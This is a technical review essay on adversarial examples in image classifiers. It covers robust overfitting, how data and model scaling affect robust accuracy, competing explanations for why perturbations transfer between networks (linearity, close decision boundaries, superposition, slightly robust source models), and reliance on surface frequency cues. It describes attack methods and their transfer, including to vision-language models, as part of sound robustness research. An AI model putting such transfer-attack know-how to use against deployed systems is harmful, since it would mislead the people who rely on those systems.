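Choosing the stopping point by test error makes the results in the middle column look slightly better than they should, but chance differences on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images are far too small to explain a gap of eight points. Stopping at the best point made plain adversarial training about as good as TRADES, a more complex method with a reported robust error of 43.4%. Larger networks did not prevent the late rise in robust error, and no other single remedy did significantly better than stopping early.

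This is a standard case of overfitting, but overfitting explains only part of the problem. Stopping early on CIFAR-10 reduced robust error by 8.2 percentage points, to 43.2%. The finding is about adversarially trained networks, since ordinary ones have almost no robust accuracy to lose at that perturbation size.

### Fragile networks that have not overfitted

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, prove that a network can learn from clean labels, generalise well and still be fragile, so overfitting is not the only cause of fragility. Their data have no label noise and form k clusters, whose centres have length √d and lie nearly at right angles to one another. All the images in a cluster have the same label. The networks have one hidden layer and are trained by an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

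Once the training loss is low enough, such a network converges to a solution that is accurate on new images, and so avoids harmful overfitting, however many parameters it has. But if both classes contain a fair share of the clusters, a change with an L2 size of about √(d/k) flips the network's answer on almost every image. A robust network also exists, and fooling it takes a change larger than √d/8.

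A linear classifier shows why. With d = 10,000, k = 100 and centres at exact right angles, each centre has a length of 100 and any two are 141 apart. A classifier that picked the nearest centre would withstand a change of about 70 to an image at a centre. A linear classifier could instead compute a score by adding up the image's similarity to all the centres of one class and subtracting its similarity to all the others. An attacker could cancel that score by shifting the image by a hundredth of each centre. These 100 small steps are at right angles, so their combined size is only 10. Frei and colleagues prove that the trained networks, though not linear, are sensitive to all the clusters at once in much the same way.

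In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analysed gradient descent on similar data and proved that each hidden unit does learn an almost even average of cluster centres. When they trained the network to identify each input's cluster, not just its class, it learned the centres separately and became about as robust as the data allow. Sanyal and colleagues had seen a similar effect on CIFAR-100. A network trained on the dataset's 100 detailed classes, with its outputs summed within each broader group, was harder to fool than one trained only on the broader groups. More detailed labels do not remove noise from the data, so these improvements are hard to explain as a reduction in overfitting.

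The proofs refute the claim that good generalisation from clean data guarantees robustness, even though they cover only small networks and neatly clustered data. Real photographs are much messier.

### What more data and larger models have achieved

The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues suggests that robust accuracy should rise with more data, and it has. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images from generative models. They fitted the results with the formula

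loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. B and E also depend on how realistic the artificial images are. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) likewise stresses that poor artificial images limit the benefit of adding more.

Their best network trained on 300 million artificial images and reached 74% robust accuracy against AutoAttack at a limit of 8/255, up from the previous record of 71%. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks that is usually slightly harder to withstand than PGD alone. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real training images, so raising robust accuracy from 47% in 2018 to 74% took several thousand times as many images, along with larger networks and better training methods.

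The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. In a small test, Bartoldson and colleagues found that people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly one in ten no longer looked like its original class. The predicted ceiling is therefore about human level, which suggests that most of the remaining errors come from a lack of data and computing power rather than a fixed limit of networks. But reaching it with 2024 methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times as many as their best network used, and an extrapolation that long is very uncertain.

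Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 survey of 186 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench, lists a best robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at the same limit. That model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. On average, the leaderboard's robust CIFAR-10 models at this limit were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture.

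These gains are good evidence that robust networks need far more data. But they all came from adversarial training, so they don't show that extra data alone would make an ordinary network robust.

### Does overfitting also explain transfer?

Overfitting can clearly make a network fragile, but most of these experiments do not test whether it also explains why the same perturbation fools many networks. Nakkiran's experiment with squares, the label-noise experiments of Sanyal and colleagues and the training curves of Rice and colleagues all measure attacks on the network used to design them. A direct test would be to train two networks on separate sets of noisy squares and try each one's adversarial examples on the other. The networks would memorise different images, so random label noise gives little reason to expect transfer.

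The proof by Schmidt and colleagues bears on transfer because it constructs a single perturbation from the n training images that fools every learning algorithm on about half of new images. All these algorithms learn from the same images, but for the averaging classifier one can also work out what happens when the training images differ. The perturbation is the average of the training images, each multiplied by its label, scaled down by a factor of n/(n + σ²). It cancels almost the whole score of a classifier trained on those images. If the classifier learned from n other images, the leftover noise in the two averages is unrelated, and the perturbation cancels only a share n/(n + σ²) of the score. That share is 10% when n is a ninth of σ², and the theorem applies when n is even smaller relative to σ². In this model, overfitting produces strong transfer between methods trained on the same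 images but little transfer between methods trained on separate sets.

Frei and colleagues' result predicts that attacks will transfer even between networks trained on disjoint sets. Their perturbation depends only on the cluster centres and their labels, so it works on every network that the training they analyse can produce from the same source, whichever images the network learned from. The direction of the perturbation also predicts the label of new images, as a non-robust feature would. This result fits the substantial transfer between MNIST networks trained on disjoint halves better than an explanation based on sampling accidents does. Nakkiran's attacks on CIFAR-10, which do not transfer, look more like accidents of one network.

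Systematic label errors could cause adversarial examples to transfer between networks trained on disjoint sets. If annotators regularly labelled a certain kind of wolf as a dog, both halves of the dataset would contain the mistake, and both networks could learn it. But a larger sample from the same source would contain the mistake too, so the networks would learn it more thoroughly.

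## What else could make different models share the same errors?

Two networks that rely on the same predictive but fragile pattern will make the same errors when an attacker reverses it. Shared errors can also come from how networks calculate, the shape of the data, or how networks store what they have learned. These causes can act together, so separating them requires cases where we would expect them to have different effects.

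### Small changes that add up

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. Suppose an attacker wants to lower the score and may change each pixel by up to ε. The best choice is to lower every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and raise every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. The score then falls by

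ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n,

where m is the average size of a weight.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If the average weight is 0.05 and ε is 0.1, the score falls by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.9. In logistic regression, that turns a score of 2 (88% confidence in the right class) into −1.9 (87% confidence in the wrong one). Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, random changes typically move the score by only 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14, or 28 times less.

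Tanay and Griffin object that the ordinary score also grows with the number of pixels, so having many pixels does not in itself make a classifier fragile. For example, doubling an image's height and width gives four times as many pixels, but a classifier that gives each one a quarter of the weight will produce the same scores as the classifier for the smaller image, both with and without the attack. Fragility depends on the size of the attack's change to the score, ε · m · n, relative to the scores of ordinary images.

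In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argue that deep networks behave much like linear models because their designers choose nearly linear units, which are easy to train. When they moved an MNIST digit steadily in the FGSM direction, a maxout network's score for each class changed along a series of straight lines.

The same arithmetic explains how errors can transfer. Suppose the attacker uses the weights of model A to attack model B, and a share q of B's weights have the same sign as A's. If agreement does not depend on the size of the weights, B's score changes by

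ε · m · n · (2q − 1).

With the numbers above, 75% agreement gives a change of 2.0, half the full effect. Even 55% agreement gives 0.39, nearly three times the typical effect of random noise, so the two models only need to be roughly alike.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy suggest that networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. This classifier learns about the same weights from different subsets of the images because learning algorithms generalise. Their maxout network and softmax regression often agree on the wrong label, which fits this explanation, but Goodfellow and his colleagues say it does not account for all the shared mistakes.

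Linearity is hard to separate from shared predictive features as an explanation for transfer, because a linear classifier gets its weights by learning to predict labels. The two explanations differ when models use the same patterns in different ways. A unit in a radial basis function (RBF) network responds most strongly near a particular point, and its response fades as an image moves away, whereas a linear unit's response can keep growing. Replacing linear units with RBF units should therefore reduce transfer if linearity causes it, even when both networks rely on the same patterns, but transfer should continue if shared patterns are sufficient.

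There is some evidence that linearity makes models share errors. A shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 1.2% in its mistakes, while a maxout network misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. But RBF networks generalise poorly, so this one probably did not use the same patterns as the maxout network. When Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tried deeper models of this kind, every one that resisted attack had a high training error. A fair test needs a network that is much less linear but still accurate.

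### Decision boundaries that lie close together

An attacker who can move an image well past a model's decision boundary has many directions to choose from. Suppose the boundary is flat and 1 unit from the image, and the attacker can move the image 5 units. A direction will reach the boundary if at least a fifth of the movement is straight towards it. Tramèr and colleagues prove that if the required fraction is α, up to 1/α² such directions can be at right angles to one another, which gives 25 here. The more of these directions two models each have, the more likely it is that some will fool both.

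They counted these directions on MNIST with an L2 limit of 5. Spread evenly, that is 0.18 per pixel, about three times the smallest changes that fooled the networks of Szegedy and colleagues. For a pair of fully connected networks, an average of 44 directions fooled the first network, and 25 of those also fooled the second. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. Between two convolutional networks, the kind that researchers more often use for images, only about 2 of 15 directions transferred.

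Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart the models' boundaries were. In the adversarial direction, one network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. Adversarial training of the second network widened the gap to 0.63, which is still small compared with a change of 5. In random directions too, most pairs of models had boundaries that were closer to each other than to the image. These models therefore resembled each other quite generally, not only along patterns that predict labels.

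If adversarial examples transfer because models have close boundaries, any perturbation that goes far enough past one boundary should cross the other, whatever its content, whereas the content should matter if they transfer because of predictive patterns. Nakkiran's non-transferring examples are evidence that content matters, because they had the same size limit as ordinary ones but hardly ever fooled a newly trained network. So on CIFAR-10, the boundaries of separately trained networks cannot be close together in every direction in which one of them is fragile.

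### A perturbation made without a model

Some shared errors follow from the data alone. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average images of two classes, and let

δ = (μ₊ − μ₋) / 2.

Let δ be half the difference between the first class's average image and the second's. If an attacker subtracts δ from every image in the first class and adds it to every image in the second, both class averages move to the same midpoint, so every linear classifier gives the two classes the same average score. The attacker can calculate δ without access to any model, and the change is small if the two original averages are close together.

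Tramèr and colleagues extend this to other models by treating a network as a linear classifier applied to features that its earlier layers compute. They prove that shifting images along δ will fool the network on at least some of them if two conditions hold:

- The final weights point roughly along the difference between the class averages in feature space. The cosine of the angle between the two, Δ, must be well above the network's error rate.
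- Moving the pixels towards the other class's average also moves the features mainly towards that class's average. If a is the movement in that direction and s is the movement sideways, both in units of half the distance between the averages, the average of a must be at least 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) times the average size of s.

They tested this on the task of telling MNIST 3s from 7s, shifting every image by an L2 distance of 4.

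| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy on shifted images | Second condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | Yes |
| Quadratic (uses products of pixels) | 99.3% | 51% | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | No |

One simple shift made three quite different models no more accurate than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. The convolutional network got 24% of the shifted images wrong, even though the theorem does not cover it.

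These results do not favour geometry over predictive features, because the difference between class averages is itself a pattern that predicts the label. The altered digits sometimes contained a faint "ghost" of the other digit. Separating the two explanations would require a dataset whose classes have the same average image but differ in other ways that predict the label. Shifting images along δ would then do nothing, so any transfer would have to come from something else.

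### A dataset on which examples did not transfer

Two models can both be accurate and fragile without sharing adversarial examples, as a counterexample built by Tramèr and colleagues shows. They started with a linear and a quadratic model for telling 3s from 7s, both more than 98% accurate. Adversarial examples made with perturbations with an L2 norm of 4 transferred between these starting models more than 60% of the time.

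They then changed two pixels at the centre of every image. The two pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. Their product therefore identified the digit, but neither pixel predicted it alone. A quadratic model can use the product, but a linear model cannot.

After training on these images, both models were still easy to fool. An ordinary gradient attack worked on the linear model, and changing the signs of the centre pixels worked on the quadratic one. But neither change fooled the other model, and an attacker had to combine the two to fool both.

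Transfer therefore doesn't follow from fragility alone. We would also expect this result if transfer depends on shared predictive patterns, since each model relied on a different pattern that predicts the label. The dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset has the same effect.

### Slightly robust source models

If errors transfer because networks detect similar things in an image, transfer should depend on which network the attacker uses as the source. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon compared versions of ResNet-50 adversarially trained with different L2 limits. They altered 1,000 ImageNet images, each by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale, and counted how often other networks predicted the attacker's chosen class. In the table, ViT is a vision transformer, whose architecture is very different from ResNet-50's, and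 CLIP is a model that learns to match images with captions instead of class labels.

| Network under attack | Source: ordinary training | Source: L2 limit 0.1 | Source: L2 limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Spread over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a limit of 0.1 is less than a tenth of one brightness level per value, yet it greatly increased transfer to every network in the table. Transfer to the convolutional networks then fell as the source became more robust.

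In a second experiment, the researchers altered one image until the source network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to a different image. They then measured how similar the responses to the two images were in the last hidden layer of another network, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two responses point in the same direction. With an ordinary source, the average similarity was 0.33 in VGG16 and 0.07 in ViT. With a source trained at a limit of 0.1, it rose to 0.53 and 0.20. At a limit of 5, it fell to 0.33 and 0.09.

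*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* concludes that ordinary networks may have little in common beyond a few very vulnerable features, while a slightly robust network shares features with all of them. Very robust networks probably don't use many of the fragile patterns that ordinary networks use, so attacks designed against very robust networks don't change those patterns.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that a slightly robust network has so much in common with the others because many fragile patterns are small parts of larger, recognisable ones, such as a dog's nose. An attack on a slightly robust network has to change more of the dog, and this also changes the small parts that various ordinary networks rely on.

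To test this, they trained a network on perturbed images with switched labels, as in the relabelling experiment, and tested it on images filtered by a robust network. If fragile patterns had nothing to do with recognisable ones, the trained network's accuracy would be expected to be no better than chance. On nine groups of ImageNet classes it was 22% to 24%, compared with about 11% for guessing. On CIFAR-10 it was only 11% to 14%, compared with 10% for guessing, so the evidence there is weak.

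Unlike the simplest version of the feature account, this one allows ordinary networks to use different predictive patterns. A perturbation made for ResNet-50 could then teach a new transformer to recognise real classes without fooling a transformer trained on ordinary images. If all networks used the same patterns, perturbations that teach an architecture should also fool networks of that architecture trained on ordinary images, as they did for the five architectures that Ilyas and colleagues compared. Repeating the relabelling experiment with ViT as the second network would test this well, because examples made for an ordinary ResNet-50 rarely fool ViT.

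### Robust networks that share errors with one another

Adversarially trained networks may be especially likely to share errors. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 architectures adversarially and compared some of them with ordinarily trained versions. The table shows the attacked networks' average accuracy over 32 pairs, so lower figures mean more transfer.

| Source of the adversarial examples | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
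|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained networks | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary networks | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Comparisons are safest within a column, where the targets are the same. Adversarially trained sources reduced accuracy more in both columns, and the difference was much larger when the targets were also adversarially trained. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads networks to learn similar robust features, which gives them a shared weakness.

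Adversarial examples made for robust models do not always transfer better. In the 2014 tests on MNIST, examples made for an adversarially trained maxout network caused a 40.9% error rate in an ordinary one. That is less than half the error rate that examples made for one ordinary network caused in the ensemble of twelve. The adversarial training used perturbations of 0.25 per pixel, so this source may also have been too robust to share fragile patterns with ordinary networks.

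Different models may also share errors because the perturbation is large. Awad and colleagues allowed changes of 16 on the 0–255 scale and counted any wrong answer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that changes this large can damage an image enough to confuse models that have no particular weakness in common. They recommend a limit of 4 and count only images that every model classifies correctly before the change. Even under these stricter rules, they found transfer among robust classifiers. Robust networks with different architectures could share more errors than two networks with the same architecture if only one of those two was robust.

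Architecture may matter more in other tasks. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared programs that detect faked images and found that transfer depended strongly on the pair of detectors. Shared architecture mattered more with one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more with another. The study did not directly compare the detectors' internal representations, so it does not show whether similar representations were the reason.

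### Weak transfer between vision-language models

Large vision-language models answer questions about pictures. In a typical design, an image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, which a language model processes together with the question. Two vision-language models can therefore share one of these parts and differ in the other.

Wang and colleagues kept the language model fixed and changed only the encoder. Adversarial images made for a system with CLIP's standard encoder transferred only weakly to systems with adversarially trained encoders. Transfer was stronger among systems whose encoders were all robust. Sharing a language model was therefore not enough to produce shared errors, which depended on what the encoders had in common.

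Attacks transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 to CLIP succeeded only 0.4% of the time, but using a more robust ResNet-50 raised the rate to 26.7%, so the low figure doesn't show that the ordinary ResNet-50 and CLIP have no common weakness. The two models differ in architecture, training data and training task, so the figure also can't show which difference matters. Training encoders that differ in only one of these respects would help identify it. If shared predictive patterns are the main cause of transfer, changing the images or the task should reduce it more than changing the architecture.

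### Storing more features than there is room for

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers. Many researchers suppose that each thing a network detects, such as fur or a wheel, corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, and they call these directions features. A space with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it forces some of the directions to overlap.

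Suppose a layer has 100 dimensions and already stores 100 features at right angles to one another. A 101st feature that overlaps equally with all of them has an overlap of 0.1 with each. Only a few of the 100 are active on an ordinary image, so they hardly affect the 101st. But an attacker who raises all 100 by 0.05 raises the 101st by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. The calculation is the same as for a linear classifier, with overlaps in place of weights.

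*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced this explanation of adversarial examples. In its small artificial networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, but the researchers hesitated to say how much superposition matters in practice.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended these experiments, using networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When each feature was active less often, the networks stored more features and became easier to disrupt. The relationship also held in reverse, with adversarial training reducing superposition. Ordinary networks had about twice as much overlap between features as robust ones.

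Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity using a small number of features at a time. They trained the autoencoders on versions of the ImageNet network ResNet-18. The approximations were more accurate for robust versions, which the researchers take as a sign of less superposition. A PGD attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351.

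Both results fit the feature account as well as superposition. A robust network that ignores fragile patterns has fewer things to represent, which could make its activity easier to describe. The results also concern how easily one network is fooled, not whether two networks share errors.

### Superposition and transfer

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested transfer directly in an artificial task. Each input contained amounts of evidence for several classes, and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence, so the researchers could recalculate it after every attack. The networks had to represent seven classes in two dimensions, so the directions for the classes were spread around a circle.

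The best attack from class j to class k changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to

vᵢ · (vₖ − vⱼ),

where v is the direction that the network uses for a class. This depends only on the lengths of the directions and the angles between them. If one network's arrangement is a rotated copy of another's, the same attack is best against both. If the classes are in a different order around the circle, a change that helps the attacker in one network may hinder the attack in the other.

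Stevinson and colleagues controlled the order by changing which kinds of evidence tended to occur together. They trained networks from different random starts on each version of the data.

| Evidence in the training data | Arrangement of classes in different networks | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent for each class | Varies widely | 5% |
| Occurs in pairs | Partly the same | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes tend to occur together, in a ring | Nearly the same | 98% |

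When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. So compression was enough to make these networks fragile, and a shared arrangement was enough to make their errors transfer. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability but not necessary for it.

The 98% figure does not rule out predictive patterns, however. When evidence for neighbouring classes occurs together, evidence for one class can help predict another, so the attack might be using a real statistical pattern in the data. The relabelling experiment could check this. If the perturbations transfer between the compressed networks but a new network trained on them learns nothing about the correct classes, superposition is the better explanation.

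Another test is to widen the networks while keeping the data and accuracy the same. If superposition causes transfer, this should reduce it. The feature account gives no reason to expect a reduction, because the same patterns would still predict the labels.

The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output and used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten. The explanation therefore worked better for the two-dimensional networks, but few people would use them because they were only 58.7% accurate on ordinary images, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional ones.

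Strong regularisation had a similar effect without a narrow layer. As the researchers increased the penalty on large weights, the networks' effective dimensions fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Networks from different random starts also arranged the classes in similar ways, with cats close to dogs, for example. That would help errors to transfer, but similar-looking classes could also help them to transfer through shared predictive patterns.

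### Do real networks mix unrelated features?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata questioned how much superposition real networks contain and argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for it. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early ImageNet classifier in which single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes this to faults in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. After ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

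Studies of language models give similar evidence. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also conclude that neurons are mostly sparse and easy to describe. Their co-author Owen Lewis had proposed superposition as a possible main cause of adversarial examples in 2025.

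The question is not settled. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models needed to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

These findings only indirectly weaken the case for superposition as the main cause of shared errors, because the language models process text and predict words, while the adversarial examples at issue are images. Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 is more relevant, and it poses a difficulty for the superposition account because image classifiers with more modern designs are still easy to fool.

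Even so, making every neuron easy to interpret would not remove every overlap. ResNet-18 distinguishes 1,000 ImageNet classes using a final layer of 512 dimensions, so the directions for those classes cannot all be at right angles. The superposition account also predicts little interference on ordinary inputs and a great deal on inputs that an attacker has designed to activate many features at once, so a rate of 1% on ordinary text is compatible with it.

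A direct test would compare the original InceptionV1 with Cammarata's improved version. If superposition causes much of the transfer, the networks with cleaner neurons should be harder to fool and share fewer errors. If they are just as easy to fool and share just as many errors, the cause must be something the improvements did not change, such as the predictive patterns in ImageNet.

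## Can a high test score come from superficial cues shared by the training and test images?

A network that has learned a predictive pattern in ImageNet will do well on ImageNet's test images, even if the pattern has little to do with the objects in them. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, proposed that this explains how networks can be both accurate and easy to fool.

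Jo and Bengio described two ways for a model to generalise. It can learn the concept behind a label, such as what makes something a ship, or it can learn superficial cues that the training and test images share. If it learns the cues, an adversarial example would work by destroying them. Jo and Bengio suspected that convolutional networks (CNNs) tend to rely on such cues.

### Two networks with the same score

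Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of ships and cars. One network recognises shapes and correctly classifies 95% of images from any camera. Another uses only a blue tint, which the dataset's camera happened to give to 95% of the ships and 5% of the cars.

| Test images | Network that uses shape | Network that uses tint |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the same camera | 95% | 95% |
| A camera that tints nothing | 95% | 50% |
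| A camera that tints 95% of cars and 5% of ships | 95% | 5% |

An ordinary test set corresponds to the first row, so it does not distinguish the two networks. If the shape network were right only 90% of the time, the test would even favour the wrong network, because the tint network would score five points higher. If the two cues' errors were also independent, a network that used both cues would be no more accurate than the tint network, because tint would be more reliable whenever the cues disagreed. Training for accuracy alone would therefore not favour using shape.

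In their article on shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that successfully detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and this helped because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. A random split puts scans from every hospital in both the training and test sets, so recognising the hospital also raises the score on an ordinary test.

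### What a test score establishes

Sampling error is small on a large test set. For an accuracy of 95% on 10,000 independent test images, the 95% sampling interval is about ±0.4 percentage points. Such a score is strong evidence that the model has not merely memorised its training images, provided that the test set contains no near-copies of them and nobody used it to tune the model. The tint network's score is equally strong evidence of this. A million test images would shrink the interval to about ±0.04 percentage points, but the score would still apply only to photographs from the same camera.

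The dispute is about which population of images the score represents. The tint network's 95% is reliable for someone who will only use that camera, but someone who wants a program that recognises ships needs to test it on images in which tint and shape are no longer correlated.

### Filtering the images

To create such a test, Jo and Bengio needed images that people would still recognise but that had different surface statistics. They used the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry the broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail and sharp edges. A filter keeps some frequencies and deletes the others:

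filtered image = F⁻¹( M · F(image) ).

Here F is the Fourier transform, F⁻¹ reverses it, and M is a mask with a 1 for each frequency to keep and a 0 for each one to delete.

On CIFAR-10, the low-frequency mask kept only the frequencies within a radius of 11 on a 32-by-32 grid, about 37% of them. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so the main content remained. The random mask deleted each frequency with a probability of 10%. Jo and Bengio drew this mask once and applied it to every image.

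They trained one network on each of the three versions of the dataset and a fourth on all three together, then tested every network on every version. The table gives the test errors of a 200-layer network.

| Training images | Unfiltered test images | Low-frequency test images | Randomly filtered test images | Largest difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% | 18.15 |
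| Low-frequency | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% | 10.74 |
| Randomly filtered | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% | 28.29 |
| All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% | 1.88 |

Jo and Bengio call the last column the generalisation gap, but it compares test sets with one another, not training error with test error.

The network trained on unfiltered images made more than four times as many errors on low-frequency images as on unfiltered ones, an increase of about 18 percentage points. Lost detail explains only about 2 of those points, because a network trained on low-frequency images misclassified just 7.07% of them, close to the first network's error rate on unfiltered images. The other 16 or so come from the mismatch between training and test images.

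The mismatch mattered less on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The low-frequency mask kept only about 6% of the frequencies in these images. A network trained on unfiltered images had an error of 1.88% on unfiltered test images and 8.31% on low-frequency ones. A network trained on low-frequency images still misclassified 4.90% of the low-frequency test images, so nearly half of the increase came from the filtered images being harder to read.

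Making the network deeper hardly reduced the gap. On CIFAR-10, a 92-layer network trained on unfiltered images had a gap of 20.21 points, compared with 18.15 for the 200-layer one. Jo and Bengio used a single random seed, so a difference of two points could be due to chance, but gaps of 18 and 28 points are far too large to be.

### Does the drop in accuracy mean that the network missed the concept?

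Jo and Bengio's experiment is good evidence that networks depend on the frequency content of their training images. Their further conclusion, that networks learn surface regularities instead of higher-level concepts, is less certain.

The network trained on unfiltered images still classified 77% of the low-frequency images correctly, when guessing would give 10%, so most of what it had learned still worked on filtered images. Cutting off frequencies abruptly also adds faint ripples around edges. A network that recognised objects by their shape might still make mistakes because it had never seen such ripples.

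The argument also depends on people recognising the filtered images almost as easily as the originals. Jo and Bengio supported this with sample images but did not measure human accuracy. The samples make it plausible, but without a human error rate, we can't tell how much of the network's 23.37% reflects a difference from people.

It is hard to say whether the network trained on low-frequency images learned concepts or surface cues. It misclassified 6.35% of unfiltered images, a lower error rate than on the low-frequency images it had trained on. This suggests that it had learned patterns that remain useful when the images include fine detail. But its error rate on randomly filtered images was 17.09%, so it was also sensitive to changes in image statistics.

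Jo and Bengio measured generalisation under shift and did not attack any of these networks, so their results bear only indirectly on adversarial examples. If adversarial examples work mainly by destroying high-frequency cues, the low-frequency network should be harder to fool than the others. Running PGD on all four networks would test this.

### Is the robustness from augmentation superficial?

Training on all three versions reduced the largest difference to 1.88 points and raised the error on unfiltered images by only 0.15 points. Jo and Bengio nevertheless thought it "far more likely" that the network had learned "a superficial robustness" than higher-level concepts. They tested the network only on filters used in training, so their results can't show whether they were right. Testing it on a filter left out of training would be a better way to find out.

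Later work found that robustness can be very narrow. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) showed that training on noisy or adversarial images made networks more accurate under high-frequency changes but less accurate under low-frequency ones, such as fog and reduced contrast. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. Training on noise with the same average frequency content as fog also lowered accuracy in the heaviest fog, from 74.29% for an ordinary network to 46.26%.

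More varied augmentation worked better. Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations chosen to improve ordinary accuracy, made networks more robust to nearly all the corruptions they tried. *AugMix* (2019) reports a similar benefit across frequencies. Certain high-frequency patterns raised an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's error rate above 80%, while a network trained with AugMix was much more robust to middle and high frequencies and remained robust to low ones. These networks were robust to many kinds of change, though they may still not have learned concepts in Jo and Bengio's sense.

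### Detail that people can barely see

Fine detail is an obvious example of a surface cue that networks might rely on. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency part, which looked almost like the original, and a high-frequency part, which people could hardly make out. They showed eight selected images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly from the high-frequency part but incorrectly from the low-frequency part, which proves that this happens but not how often.

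Wang, Wu and colleagues distinguish this reliance on fine detail from overfitting, because the detail can contain information that also holds in the test set. Their experiments with shuffled labels support the distinction. After one pass through correctly labelled images, a network could classify about 40% of the training images from their lowest frequencies alone. A network trained on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, barely learned to use those frequencies. Networks trained on real labels therefore seem to start with the broad patterns that people see and learn the detail later.

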